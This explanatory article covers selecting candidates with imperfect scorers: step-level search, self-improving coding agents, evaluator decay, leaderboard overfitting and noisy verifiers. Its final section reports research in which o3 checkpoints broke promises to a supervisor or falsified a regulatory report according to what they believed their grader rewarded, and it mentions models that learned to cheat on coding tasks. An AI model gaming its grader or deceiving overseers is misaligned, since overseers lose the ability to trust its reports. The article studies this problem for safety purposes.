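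A control run that replaces the scores with random numbers and keeps everything else the same would separate the explanations. If the random beam matches a single sample while the perplexity beam does worse, the scorer is steering the search toward wrong answers. Dalal and colleagues recommend comparing beam widths of one and two on a small labeled set before going wider, which is sound advice regardless of the theory.

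### Errors that accumulate over many steps

A search that discards partial solutions can lose the right answer early and never recover it. If a search keeps one partial solution and has a 5% chance of choosing a dead end at each step, it has only a 36% chance of still being on a workable path after 20 steps. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove that such risks compound over the steps when a process reward model has limited bias and independent normal noise. A wider beam is safer because a search that keeps four partial solutions fails only if at least four dead ends outscore every workable one.

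The argument assumes that a dead end is final, which is too pessimistic for a language model that can notice a mistake and go back. It also compares the search with a perfect one. A model that writes a single solution without selection runs into dead ends too, and does so more often than the search when the search's score is informative.

Best-of-n is a more demanding comparison because it applies the score only once, to complete solutions. Step-level search can put more computation into promising beginnings, but the surviving candidates may all share the same beginning. If the reward model overrated it, every final answer builds on that mistake. Joo and Klabjan cite earlier work by Cinquin and colleagues in which tree search guided by a process reward model did worse than best-of-n, and the gap grew with depth.

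Their remedy is to keep partial solutions that differ from each other. At each step, the search chooses the set with the highest value of

total score − B × √(sum of similarities).

The sum runs over every ordered pair of solutions, including each solution paired with itself. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and B sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is 4 for two identical solutions and 2 for two unrelated ones, which gives square roots of 2 and 1.41. With B equal to 1, the search will therefore accept a second solution that scores up to 0.59 lower if it is unrelated to the first. The method is called *maximin* because it maximizes the worst case, since the penalty equals the largest total error the set could contain if similar solutions have similar errors.

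Joo and Klabjan tested it on math questions with two small language models and one process reward model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, the percentages right were:

| Language model and number of solutions | Best-of-n | Ordinary step-level search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
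| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Maximin beat best-of-n in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, while ordinary step-level search beat it in only one. Across all four test sets, maximin was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings. Joo and Klabjan report average relative improvements over ordinary step-level search of 17% to 35%, but most of that comes from two sets of 30 very hard questions, where a few more correct answers produce a large relative gain. On the two larger sets, the relative change ranged from −0.2% to 6%.

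Another test, on 100 questions, added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward model's scores. Ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while maximin lost 1.4%. Maximin added less than 1% to the running time at its default settings, so it is easy to try where step-level search already works. Maximin can't help if the reward model overrates dead ends of every kind, because then a varied set is no safer than a uniform one.

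### Choosing parents for self-improving coding agents

A coding agent consists of a language model and the surrounding software: its instructions, its tools, and its procedure for planning and checking its work. Some searches let the agent edit this software, but not the model, then test the new version on programming tasks and let promising versions edit themselves. Whoever runs such a search has to decide which versions should become parents.

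*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses parents largely by their benchmark scores. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it replaces the proof with a test. The system keeps every version that can still edit code, and a version's chance of being picked as a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a system that does better on coding tasks is also better at improving itself, because self-improvement is a coding task.

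Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. A version of the system that always edited its latest agent did worse. The best agent's lineage had two dips, where a child scored below its parent but later descendants outscored all their ancestors. A search that accepted only improvements would have ended this lineage at the first dip. Still, the dips are weak evidence that a poor agent can be a good parent, because the system tested most agents on no more than 60 tasks. With that few tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 6 points, so a dip may be due to chance.

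Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well the assumption holds in finished searches by comparing the score used to choose each parent with the best result among its descendants. They also proposed a different score, the share of tasks passed by an agent and all its descendants combined. This score is based on the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, a group with a common ancestor.

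For example, suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 15 of 50, while agent B passes 5 of 10 and its descendants pass 30 of 50. A has the better score, but its lineage has passed 35% of its tasks, against 58% for B's. To pick a parent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random plausible pass rate for each lineage and chooses the agent whose lineage has the highest draw. The draws vary more for lineages with few results, so it sometimes chooses from those too.

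The table gives correlations with the best descendant's performance. The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose predictions rest on more test results. SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) is another earlier system that relies on benchmark scores. Polyglot is a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
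|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's benchmark score is a poor but usable predictor of how its descendants will perform. A correlation of 0.44 is what a breeder gets by selecting animals on their own records when heritability is about 0.2. The lineage measure does better because it includes descendants' results, just as a bull's offspring reveal more about its breeding value than its own growth does. Wang and colleagues removed the results most closely tied to the outcome before calculating the lineage measure's correlation. The comparison is still imperfect because each system's figures come from its own search and describe different agents. The measure also has no advantage for judging a new agent, whose lineage consists only of itself.

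The measure is also limited because it averages over descendants, whereas the searcher wants the best one. A parent with one excellent child and several failures may get a mediocre score. The system partly corrects for this by testing promising agents more often, which gives their results more weight in the lineage.

With 800 task evaluations each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine (53.3%). SICA, which broke down partway through, reached 50.0%. On Polyglot, the three systems scored 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, respectively. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine was larger in computing time, with 517 processor-hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. It also runs edits and tests in parallel and can stop testing an agent after a few failures, so the lineage measure is not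 the only cause of these differences.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the lineage measure for choosing parents but gives the editing agent more evidence, such as its attempts at several tasks or another lineage's attempt at a task it failed. With a newer language model, the search raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. Better proposals can therefore matter a great deal even when the rule for choosing parents stays the same.

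### Judging edits before running them

Testing each new agent uses most of the budget in these searches, so researchers have tried scoring agents from their code alone. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) uses a language model to compare the code of two agents at a time, then combines the results into a ranking. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing one agent on 50 Polyglot tasks cost about $6. Over 50 agents, the ranking's rank correlation with later accuracy was 0.40 when the model was given only the code changes and 0.68 when it was given the complete files.

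The judge also found a problem that the search scores didn't reflect. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent with the best search score passed 19 of 50 tasks, but it averaged only 28.1% in three runs on the full set of 89, slightly below the 29.2% of the agent that started the search. The judge had pointed out from the code that the top-scoring agent's main new feature was switched off by default. The agent the judge preferred had passed 18 of the 50 tasks and averaged 36.7% on the full set. This is only one search, and it mainly illustrates the familiar problem that a winner's search score tends to overstate its performance.

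There is less evidence about choosing parents. Fu and colleagues describe one agent that the judge ranked above more accurate agents and whose child became the best in the search. However, their correlations compare the ranking with each agent's own accuracy, not with how good its descendants were.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tested a much simpler predictor. Before each search, they had the model write 96 edits to an agent and measured how well each edited version performed. They then fitted a linear formula whose inputs were the parent's pass rate and eight numbers summarizing the edit's text. During the search, the model proposed eight edits at a time, and they used the formula to choose one to run.

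The formula's rank correlation with measured performance was only 0.18 to 0.34 on edits not used to fit it. Choosing the best of eight has a selection intensity of 1.42, so the gain formula suggests that even with these correlations, the chosen edit should be roughly a quarter to a half of a standard deviation better than the average edit. At the first step, where all eight edits had the same parent, the chosen edit scored 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points higher on separate tasks than an edit taken without ranking.

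They ran each method twelve times with the same number of evaluations. One comparison method used only the parent's pass rate, and another used the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents. The final agents passed these percentages of separate tasks (HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems):

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
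|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 22.0 |
| Parent's pass rate only | 85.3 | 60.4 | 84.2 | 23.0 |
| Huxley-Gödel rule | 86.5 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 25.7 |
| Scoring edits | 86.6 | 65.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 |

Scoring edits gave the highest average in all four columns. On HumanEval+, its advantage over the parent's pass rate was statistically clear with GPT-4o (2.8 points, 95% interval 0.7 to 5.0) but not with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.3 points, −0.8 to 3.3). The Polyglot differences of about 5 points are large compared with the variation between runs. The lead over the Huxley-Gödel rule is less certain. It was 1.9 points with GPT-4o on HumanEval+ (interval −0.9 to 4.7) and almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

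The formula predicts how well an edited agent will perform, so it can help later generations only by giving them better parents. Preparing it used 83% of the evaluations on Polyglot, which left enough for 24 edits during the search, compared with 144 under the Huxley-Gödel rule. Reusing one fitted formula in several searches would save many of those evaluations, provided the formula stayed accurate as the agents changed.

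## Keeping the score accurate over repeated rounds

A correlation between score and goal measured before a search begins describes only the candidates that existed then. It usually falls as the search goes on, because promotion leaves candidates that are more alike, later candidates differ from those used to develop the evaluator, and the search can start to overfit test cases it keeps reusing.

### Why survivors are harder to rank

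If scores and true values have a correlation of 0.70 and the search promotes the top 10% of candidates by score, the correlation among those promoted is only about 0.37. It drops even though the evaluator hasn't changed, because the promoted candidates all have similarly high scores, while their true values still vary for reasons the score doesn't capture.

The formulas in *Effects of preselection of genotyped animals on reliability and bias*, a study of dairy cattle, give the size of the drop. Selection reduces the variance of the scores by a share k = i(i − x), where i is the selection intensity and x is the cutoff in standard deviations above the mean. For the top 10%, i is 1.755 and x is 1.282, so k is 0.831. The variance of the true values falls only by kr², or 41%. The correlation among survivors is therefore

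r × √((1 − k) / (1 − kr²)) = 0.70 × √(0.169 / 0.593) = 0.37.

| Correlation before selection | Top half promoted | Top 10% promoted | Top 1% promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

A second selection by the same score therefore gains less than the first. If the score has a correlation of 0.70 with true value, keeping the top tenth raises the average true value by 1.23 standard deviations, and keeping the top tenth of those raises it by only 0.64 more.

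Selection narrows the range of scores, so trusted evaluations of survivors can show a correlation as low as 0.37 even when the evaluator is as accurate as before. The slope β from the gain formula is a better guide, because selecting on the score doesn't change it if the relation is a straight line. If the slope among survivors matches the original, only the range has narrowed, but if it has dropped, the evaluator has become less accurate. The narrow range also makes the slope hard to measure. In this example, 200 labeled survivors give a slope of 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.12.

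Breeders call the loss of variance the Bulmer effect. According to *Response to genomic selection*, k is usually between 0.7 and 0.9 in breeding. Crossing the survivors restores some of the variation, and so does editing promoted programs, but the new candidates may not resemble the ones the evaluator was trained on.

### How fast accuracy decays in breeding

Genomic selection shows both effects together. A breeder records DNA and trait measurements from a training population, fits a model that predicts breeding value from DNA markers, and uses it to choose parents without waiting to measure their traits. Most markers predict the trait only because they lie near genes that affect it, and each generation of crossing breaks up some of those pairings.

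In *Optimizing progeny allocation strategies in breeding schemes while updating genomic prediction models*, Hamazaki, Tsuda and Iwata (2026) simulated a crop with 250 plants per generation. Without retraining of the prediction model, the correlation between predicted and true values fell to about 0.2 by the second generation in almost every setting and to nearly zero by the fourth. Genetic gains stopped at the second generation. Retraining the model in the second generation brought the correlation back to about 0.75, close to its starting value, and gains continued to the end of the simulation. The correlation then began to fall again, so the benefit of one retraining lasts only a few generations.

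Real populations seem to lose accuracy more slowly than the simulated one. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* cites data on commercial pigs showing that accuracy fell by 19% for growth traits and 41% for fitness traits over nine generations. The simulated model learned from only 250 plants, which may explain part of the difference. *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens* also reports that accuracy fell substantially without retraining, though less than the hens' growing genetic distance from the training population had suggested.

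Updating the training data matters more than which candidates the breeder adds. *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection* (Neyhart, Tiede and colleagues, 2017) simulated 15 cycles of barley breeding, with 1,000 candidates per cycle and 150 newly measured lines added each time. Adding the lines with the best predictions, or a mix of the best and worst, worked well in the early cycles. In the long run, all the updating methods performed about equally, and all did better than never updating. Training on the most recent 764 lines worked slightly better than training on every line since the start.

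### A perfect checker whose measured accuracy falls

A searcher can also wrongly conclude that a working evaluator has decayed, and retrain it. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study a target with two required conditions, F and M. One checker scores only F. The searcher audits it by calculating the AUC of its scores on the latest candidates, which here is the chance that a candidate meeting both conditions outscores one that doesn't.

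Let q be the share of failures that already meet F and fail only M. A perfect checker gives a score of 1 to every candidate that meets F and 0 to the rest, so every success scores 1. It beats a failure that lacks F, which scores 0, and ties with a failure that meets F, which counts as half a win. Adding up the two groups gives

AUC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 1/2 = 1 − q/2.

If the search learns to meet F faster than it learns to meet M, q rises toward 1 and the perfect checker's AUC falls toward 0.5, the value for random guessing.

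Cieślak and Łubiński saw this happen when they trained language models on pairs of high- and low-scoring outputs. In one task, the model designed 3D-printed engines that had to be feasible to build (F) and meet a mass budget (M). In the other, it answered grade-school math questions from GSM8K, and each answer had to be in a marked box (F) and correct (M).

| Task and stage | Outputs meeting both conditions | Outputs meeting F | Audit AUC of the checker for F |
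|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, before training | 2.6% | 26% | 0.80 |
| Engine, after training | 9.5% | 87% | 0.51 |
| GSM8K, before training | 30.2% | 42% | 0.92 |
| GSM8K, after training | 64.7% | 98% | 0.51 |

As the models improved, even a perfect checker would have shown almost the same apparent collapse as the learned checkers, falling from 0.83 to 0.52 on the engine task and from 0.92 to 0.52 on GSM8K. When Cieślak and Łubiński compared successes only with outputs that failed F, the learned checkers still had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on the engine task and 0.995 on GSM8K.

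The low audit figure shows that the format checker can no longer help to choose among answers, because 98% of them are already in the right format. On GSM8K, picking the best of 16 answers by the sum of the two checkers' scores succeeded 67.3% of the time after training, barely more often than picking one at random. The selection needed a better checker for correctness, and the low audit figure doesn't show that the format checker needs retraining.

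The audit can even rank a worse checker above a perfect one. On a set of engine designs where q was 0.97, the learned checker had an AUC of 0.966 against designs that failed F and 0.519 against those that failed only M. Its audit AUC was therefore 0.03 × 0.966 + 0.97 × 0.519 = 0.532, compared with 0.515 for a perfect checker. The learned checker did better because its scores contained a little information about mass, which it wasn't meant to check. With these AUCs, it ranks above the perfect checker whenever q exceeds 0.64. This reversal did not occur on GSM8K, where the format checker's scores contained no useful information about correctness.

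### Retraining that makes the checker worse

Cieślak and Łubiński studied what happens when somebody acts on such an audit, using signal-processing pipelines that language models from the Llama and Phi families wrote for heart recordings. F required a valid pipeline that ran within fixed limits on time and memory. The original checkers almost perfectly separated pipelines that met F from those that did not. After training, the Llama models no longer produced any pipelines that failed F in the sets that could be audited, and the Phi models produced none in about two thirds of those sets. New data from these models therefore had few examples of the failures the checker had to catch.

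They retrained two kinds of checker, small neural networks and decision trees. These are the results for decision trees on Llama's pipelines:

| Checker | AUC for F, original pipelines | AUC for F, pipelines by an unseen model | Best-of-16 picks that violate F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.1% |
| Retrained on overall success | 0.57 | 0.49 | 20.6% |
| Retrained on correct labels for F | 0.77 | 0.78 | 17.7% |
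| Same, with old candidates added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.1% |

About 15% of picks violate F whatever the checker does, because some sets of 16 contain no pipeline that meets it. Retraining the checker on overall success damaged it in all four combinations of checker type and model family. Its AUC for F fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 for trees. Correct labels prevented nearly all the damage in three of the four combinations, but not in the fourth, because labels can't replace missing examples. Mixing in an equal number of candidates from before training prevented the damage in all four.

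Cieślak and Łubiński also worked out the effect of retraining the checker on overall success whenever the audit AUC falls by 0.05. This rule would have replaced a perfect checker in all four combinations and lowered the average AUC for F from 1.00 to 0.72. After retraining, the audit AUC rose in two combinations and fell in the other two, contrary to one of their preregistered predictions.

The algebra holds for any checker, but the evidence that retraining causes harm comes mainly from small checkers on one benchmark, whose condition can be computed exactly. Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a large language-model judge, and they do not show that any developer runs this exact loop. A smaller test on online comments, which they designed after seeing earlier results, is consistent with this evidence. With only eight failures of F left in its training data, a text classifier had an AUC of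 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised it to 0.550, while adding 80 chosen failures raised it to 0.606.

They fix this by testing each checker against its own condition, on a set that keeps old failures of that condition, and by including those failures whenever they retrain the checker. Waiting for new failures is slow because, when q is 0.97, labeling 100 random failures turns up about three that lack F.

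Whether to keep old data depends on whether its labels are still informative. In the barley result, recent data worked slightly better than all the data. Crossing changes which markers go with which genes, so old records gradually become misleading. By contrast, a pipeline that exceeded its memory limit last year still exceeds it today. A searcher should therefore keep records of failures to meet fixed conditions, but gradually drop old examples when the statistical relationship they reflect is shifting.

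### Reusing the same test cases

Even if a search never sees the answers to its test cases, every score reveals a little about them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competition leaderboards that uses only these scores. An entrant submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above half, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. With 4,000 yes-or-no questions and 1,000 random sheets, the combined sheet should score about 61%, although on new questions it would be right only half the time.

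Their remedy, the Ladder, releases less information. It stores the best score so far and compares each new submission's score with it. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, the reported score can change only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions arrive.

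With k submissions and n test cases, the attack can inflate a score on an ordinary leaderboard by an amount that grows as √(k/n). The Ladder's error grows at most as the cube root of log(kn)/n. When n is 4,000, going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 multiplies the possible inflation by ten but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 9%. The guarantee covers only the best score, since entrants learn almost nothing about submissions that fail to improve on it. A program-evolution system also needs scores for ordinary candidates, so it could use open test cases to choose parents and a Ladder on separate cases to decide which program becomes the new best.

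Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates its margin as one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the current best on the same cases. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the rankings barely changed. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can still overfit severely on small test sets.

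Ordinary competitors seem to overfit much less than the attack would allow. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives entrants a public score on one part of the hidden data and decides the winners on another. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Among the top submissions, the public score was typically inflated by less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the large gaps came from competitions whose test sets were tiny (one had 90 public cases) or whose two parts were not random samples of the same data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows several competitions chosen for their large gaps, so these examples don't indicate how common such gaps are.

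Blum and Hardt suggest one reason for the good results. People in effect follow the Ladder's rule when they use the test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum, and a calculation supports a number of about that size. If a search scores 10,000 equally good candidates, each with a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors, the highest score will overstate that candidate's accuracy by about 3.85 standard errors. This is 19 percentage points on 100 cases but 1.9 points on 10,000. Similar candidates make similar mistakes, so the overstatement in a real search will usually be smaller.

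By this standard, some well-known tests are small. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

The Kaggle results may understate the risk for automated search. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, while a program can request thousands of scores a day and follow up every small gain. Fresh cases also can't reveal a fault in the scoring rule itself, as with the transaction exploit.

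### Random and consistent errors over many rounds

Training a language model on an evaluator's scores is a search with many small rounds, and it can tolerate considerable random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (April 2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained the model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, the model wrote 16 programs, and each program's reward was the share of unit tests it passed. The researchers reversed every test result for all 16 programs with probability p, making a new random draw each time. They then evaluated the trained model on 90 other problems with correct test results.

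| Chance of reversal, p | Average training signal kept, 1 − 2p | Reward on correct tests, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

A correct group pushes the model in the right direction, and a reversed group pushes it equally hard the wrong way. If a fraction p of the groups is reversed, the average push is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, times its normal size, as shown in the middle column. Training tolerates the noise because this average still points the right way when p is below 50%. This calculation leaves out some details of the training method, such as a penalty for missing code, which the noise did not affect. The losses at 10% and 20% noise are within the margin of error, which at 20% allows a true loss of up to 2.9 percentage points.

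The structure of the noise also seemed to matter. With 10% noise, reversing individual test results gave a best reward of 0.854, while reversing whole groups gave 0.891. Errors in individual results can change which of the 16 programs looks best. The 0.854 figure comes from only two training runs.

Replacing the tests with language-model judges gave very different results. With a judge of about 30 billion parameters, the trained model's reward on correct tests peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for a model trained on correct tests throughout. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652 while the judge's own scores kept rising, much like the over-optimization curves described earlier. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller judge was right less often when it accepted one. Each judge was used in only one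 training run and graded programs from a different model, so Plesner and colleagues can't say which property of the judges caused the gap.

A likely reason is that judges repeat their mistakes. When a program is promoted because it has a feature that fools the evaluator, its descendants inherit that feature, but they don't inherit luck. Suppose 1% of programs have such a feature, and it lets them leave twice as many descendants as other programs in each round. After seven rounds, their share will be about 56%. The evaluator's initial error rate was far below the 20% random noise that did little harm in training, but selection made the errors more common. Plesner and colleagues did not test this case, because their artificial noise had no persistent blind spots.

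A low error rate on the first round's candidates is weak evidence that an evaluator will remain accurate. Stronger evidence comes from checking whether the same kind of candidate keeps scoring too high, and from measuring the error rate again after several rounds.

### When to re-measure, refresh and stop

Before the search starts, the searcher should store, for each condition, examples that fail it. The searcher should also split the test cases into a working set for routine scores, a held-out set for major promotions and a final set to use once, at the end. The intervals and thresholds below are rules of thumb.

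| When | What to measure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| After the first two rounds, then less often if the slope holds | True values of about 100 current candidates, half of them top scorers | Compare the slope and the top scorers' average true value with the last check |
| When the slope falls clearly | Which kinds of candidate the evaluator gets wrong | Retrain on new labels plus stored failures |
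| Before using a changed evaluator | Its accuracy on new candidates and on stored failures of each condition | Adopt it only if it improves on the new candidates without getting worse on the old failures |
| After every few hundred comparisons on the held-out set | The current best candidate's score on fresh cases | Replace the set if the gap exceeds two standard errors |
| When two checks in a row show no rise in true value | Whether the score has kept rising | Stop, or repair the evaluator before continuing |

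The early checks matter because accuracy can fall quickly, as it did within two generations in the simulated crop. In training, where a round may be a single small update, the searcher can count a few percent of the planned run as one round. Choosing extra top scorers does not bias the slope if the relation is a straight line. With 100 labels and candidates that vary as widely as at the start, two checks can reliably detect a fall in the slope from 0.70 to below 0.50, but not to 0.60.

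When the evaluator changes, the search has to rescore every stored candidate that can still become a parent. Otherwise, it will keep selecting candidates with inflated scores from the old evaluator.

When a search stops, the searcher should return to the candidate with the best trusted result, even if that candidate may not be the latest. In the run with the 4-billion-parameter judge, the best version appeared at about step 39 of more than 250. Regular checks with the real unit tests would have shown the decline, while the judge's scores gave no reason to stop.

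## Searching among candidates that can learn how they are scored

Evolved programs can exploit an evaluator without representing it, because the search keeps whatever scores well. A language model in training may also learn what kind of evaluator grades it and what that evaluator rewards. An exploit stops working when somebody fixes the flaw it relies on, but a model that can work out what its evaluator rewards can do the same with the repaired evaluator and on new tasks.

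### Selection for quality and for gaming skill

We can write a candidate's score as q + g, where q is its true quality and g is its *gaming skill*, the points it gains by any other means. Gaming skill is the systematic mismatch described in earlier sections, treated as a trait that candidates pass on. It includes both unthinking habits, such as a polished style that a reward model happens to score highly, and deliberate attempts to please the evaluator.

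One round of selection changes the average of any trait by i × Cov(trait, score) / SD(score), the covariance formula behind the breeder's equation. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) states the general version that evolutionary biologists use, the Price equation, with an extra term for changes between parent and offspring. If q and g are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.25, their covariances with the score are also 1 and 0.25, so the round raises quality, q, four times as much as g.

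The split changes if quality and gaming skill are correlated. If better candidates also tend to be better at gaming, with a correlation of 0.5, the covariances become 1.25 and 0.5 and the ratio drops to 2.5 to 1. With a correlation of −0.5, gaming skill does not change.

The split also shifts once a search has made the easy improvements in quality. Its candidates then differ less in quality, but there may still be new ways to game the score on new tasks. The table shows one round that promotes the top 10% of candidates, with the variance of gaming skill fixed at 0.25 and no correlation between gaming skill and quality.

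| Variance of quality | Gain in quality | Gain in gaming skill | Quality's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.39 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 17% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the gain in score shrinks by only about half, from 1.96 to 0.96, but the gain in quality shrinks by nine tenths and the gain in gaming skill doubles. If the variance of quality shrank by a fifth every round, gaming skill would account for most of the gain in score from the eighth round on.

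Selection can also start to lower quality if the condition given earlier is met. In the top row, that would require a correlation of −2 between q and g, which is impossible, but in the bottom row −0.45 is enough.

The share of the gain that comes from quality equals the slope β in the gain formula, so a searcher can detect the shift as it happens by tracking β with trusted evaluations. This method assumes that a candidate behaves the same way whoever evaluates it, which may not be true of a model that adjusts its behavior to its evaluator.

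### Testing whether a model follows its grader

*Reward-seeking* is the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that doesn't represent reward at all may still cheat by skipping difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeker may do honest work because it scores best. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that aims to do what the developers want, so observers can't tell them apart by watching them work.

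*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026; full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers coding style A and users prefer style B. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy then uses style A in 70% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 40%, the *grader gap* is 30 percentage points. A positive gap means that the model tends to favor the style it was taught the grader prefers.

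The design needs the grader and users to have conflicting preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. A change in style could then have been an attempt to please any of them. The documents also never showed AI models adopting a style, because the copies could have imitated those examples. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may not believe the statement or may treat it as a test.

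Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation against each other in pairs, using three coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoint to the late one against each of the other three, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises.

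They then replaced style with honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and must later either break the promise or leave its task unfinished. These are the rates of broken promises:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

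The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task as it did before reading any documents. It became much more honest after reading that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

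This is a serious problem for trusted evaluation. An audit would have found that the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% or 13% of the time, depending on what the checkpoint believed about its grader. Neither figure is a fixed true value that the searcher could use to correct the score.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python problems, the method always correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other tests, the model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader, possibly because the training had not overcome an existing tendency. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained in settings where the models learned to cheat on coding tasks. On one coding style, the average grader gap rose from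 33 to 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5.

There is strong evidence that some o3 checkpoints acted on beliefs about their grader, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the increase, because it comes from a single run with no comparison run that used a different reward. Later checkpoints might instead have absorbed the documents better, although the gaps between other parties changed little, which counts against this explanation. Højmark and colleagues examined it and several others and found none adequate, but they did not broadly check whether the extra training altered the models in unrelated ways. The tasks were mostly short, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

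### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments (kinds of task, each with its own grader).

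A simplified calculation shows why variety in the training environments could matter. Suppose a model can do well in each environment either by a local skill, useful only there, or by a general strategy that works everywhere. The general strategy starts a thousandth as common as each local skill. An approach becomes 10% more common in every round where the model can use it, and training lasts 100 rounds, divided equally among the environments.

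| Environments | Rounds that strengthen each local skill | Rounds that strengthen the general strategy | General strategy's frequency relative to a local skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.3 |

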